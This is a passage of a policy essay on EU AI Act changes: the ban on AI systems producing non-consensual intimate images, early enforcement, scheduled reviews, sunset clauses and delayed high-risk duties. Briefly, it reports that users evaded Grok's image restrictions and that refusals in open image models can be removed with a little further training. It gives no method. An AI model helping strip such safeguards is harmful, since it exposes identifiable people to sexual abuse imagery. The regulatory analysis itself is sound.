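The new ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system intended for this, but it can also break it with a system intended for something else. For that, three things must be true:

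1. The system's design, training, abilities or user interface make the prohibited output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get that output without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse that people observe or report.

A company might advertise a photo editor for holiday pictures, but a user can upload a photo of a colleague, type a request to remove the clothes and get a realistic nude. The output is foreseeable, because this is a well-known form of abuse, and reproducible, because most people who try get the same result. The company has to build safeguards that work, and cannot avoid this duty by pointing to its advertising or to a clause in its terms of service.

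The recitals, the explanatory part of the European Union's regulation, treat the safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A user who gets past a good filter once, after an evening of trying, has probably not shown that the outcome is reproducible. If that user posts the method and it works for everyone, the company has to respond. Grok would probably have failed this test in January. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and later blocked it where such images are illegal, but AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions.

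The rule is less strict for deployers, who break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A person who brightens holiday photos using an editor with poor safeguards does not break it. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, images of people nobody can identify, or edits that leave the level of nudity unchanged.

Open models are the hardest case. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported reasonable safeguards but asked legislators not to jeopardise open-source development. The recitals partly meet this request, since the corrections a provider must make depend on how it released the system. But someone with a copy of the weights can often remove the model's refusals with a little further training, and it is unclear whether a change that takes so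 little training counts as "significant". If it does, a provider can publish a model that others could use to cause the harm after one short training run. Otherwise, some open image models may have no lawful way onto the EU market.

This test would have kept the office assistant in the high-risk category even after its provider rewrote its documents, because an assistant that readily ranks job applicants would be high-risk until it reliably refused to. Copying the test into Annex III would still be a mistake. Ranking applicants is lawful, and nearly every capable assistant can do it, so the test would either make all of them high-risk or make them refuse ordinary work. Almost no one has a legitimate need for sexual images of a person who has not agreed to them, so the test would suit a short list of uses like that one, where refusing does little damage.

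### The first days of enforcement

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services.

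Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the day the ban took effect, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law. More worrying, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. That seems the most likely early benefit, because it is easier to fine a large company with assets in Europe than an anonymous website that may have none there.

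### Scheduled reviews in California and Canada

California's SB 53 requires a narrower review than the AI Act does. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The law's compute threshold is an obvious place to start, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. The legislature has to pass any change the department recommends.

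Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sorts the federal government's automated decisions into four levels of impact. It originally called for a review every six months, but the government later changed the interval to two years. Six months is hardly enough time to apply a rule, observe its effects and consult people about it. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, can amend the directive without a vote in Parliament, so a review can lead to new wording fairly quickly. Amending it without a vote is easier to accept because the directive binds government departments, not private companies.

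The three schemes differ most in what happens after the review. The Canadian reviewers work for the body that can change the rule. In California, the reviewers are separate from the legislators, and in the EU, whether they are separate depends on whether the change fits within an existing area. A yearly report is much less useful if the reviewers cannot act on it and nobody else has to respond. Requiring the legislature to accept or reject each recommendation within, say, six months would help and add little burden.

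### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to look at the rule again, whereas they can ignore a review. But a useful protection can lapse because they cannot agree. The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons ended this way in 2004, when Congress failed to renew it.

The AI Act sets a milder limit on the Commission's own powers. The power to change Annex III by delegated act lasts five years from August 2024 but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the period ends. The yearly reviews run for the same period, so an objection would end them too.

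Whether a category should renew or expire by default depends on which mistake legislators would regret more. Automatic renewal makes sense for a ban on abusive images, because a lapse would expose victims and a needless renewal would do little harm. Expiry is more attractive for a category that legislators created in a hurry on weak evidence, because a poor category is otherwise hard to remove.

### How rarely regulators plan for revision

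In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed US environmental, health and safety rules for what they call planned adaptation, in which officials both revise a rule when relevant knowledge improves and take steps to produce that knowledge. They found few examples, although hardly anyone disagrees with the idea in principle.

American air quality standards have one of the better review processes. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. When the agency tightened its rules on fine particles in 1997, Congress also funded a research programme on how the particles affect people, and later reviews could use the results. Even so, the agency has often missed its five-year deadline.

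The survey's definition is a useful check on newer laws, although the survey is old, covers one country and predates AI regulation. The AI Act clearly meets the first half of the definition, with more scheduled reviews than most laws have, but is weaker on the second. For its first review, the Commission relied on press reports collected by others, and most of the systems it flagged had no accompanying study. A small research budget for each flagged system would come closer to what McCray and colleagues describe. For the chatbots, it could fund a study that follows several thousand users for a year.

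### How categories shrink

The Commission can also remove a use from Annex III by delegated act, but it has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The 2026 review removed no uses, and most respondents to the consultation had not asked for removals.

The July amendment relaxed the rules by other means. It narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. Software that only makes a lift run more efficiently no longer counts, unless its failure could endanger someone. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act under which manufacturers mostly follow their own sector's law. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies in other sectors can skip some of the Act's duties because sector rules already protect people equally well.

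Some of this is sensible, since a manufacturer gains nothing from proving the same thing twice. But legislators who narrow a definition do not have to meet the test that binds the Commission when it deletes a use. They need only a majority, and the European Parliament approved this package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Arba Kokalari, one of the lead negotiators, described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The legislators promised to keep protection at an equivalent level, but nobody can check this against experience until the high-risk duties apply.

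Before relaxing a category that produces few incidents, a regulator also needs to find out why. The systems in it may be harmless, or the duties may be working. The regulator could tell by comparing these systems with similar ones just outside the category, or by lifting one duty for a trial period and seeing whether incidents increase.

### Speed and legal certainty

Companies need to know the rules before they build a product, and frequent changes make that harder. The July amendment, for example, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start, and delayed them by sixteen months. A recruitment software vendor that had done nothing to prepare was no worse off than one that had spent two years preparing, and it had saved the money. If companies come to expect such delays, fewer will prepare next time.

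Legislators defended the postponement as a way to create legal certainty. Michael McNamara, the other lead negotiator, said the package would extend some timelines while preserving the structure of the Act. The legal certainty argument has some merit because the technical standards were late, but legislators had caused much of the uncertainty themselves by setting dates before anyone knew when the standards would be ready.

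The image ban had the opposite problem: it was rushed. Providers had just over four months between its entry into force and the day it applied, and the Commission's draft guidelines on it are open for comment until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began to apply. A company that wants to know whether its filter is "adequate" has to guess. This uncertainty is a real problem but a tolerable one, because any provider can see what harm it has to prevent and can choose to block too much rather than too little. The same haste would be unreasonable for a new high-risk use, where the provider has to set up data checks, documentation and a quality system.

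The notice period should therefore depend on how much work a change demands. A ban on an abuse that everyone recognises can apply within months. Additions to the list of high-risk uses could take effect on one fixed date each year, at least twelve months after the decision, so that a small company has to check the list only once a year. Legislators could also give the Commission a new power to impose a few basic duties for two years when a serious harm fits no existing area. A sunset clause would suit this power because Parliament and the Council would have to decide within the two years whether the evidence justified a permanent category.
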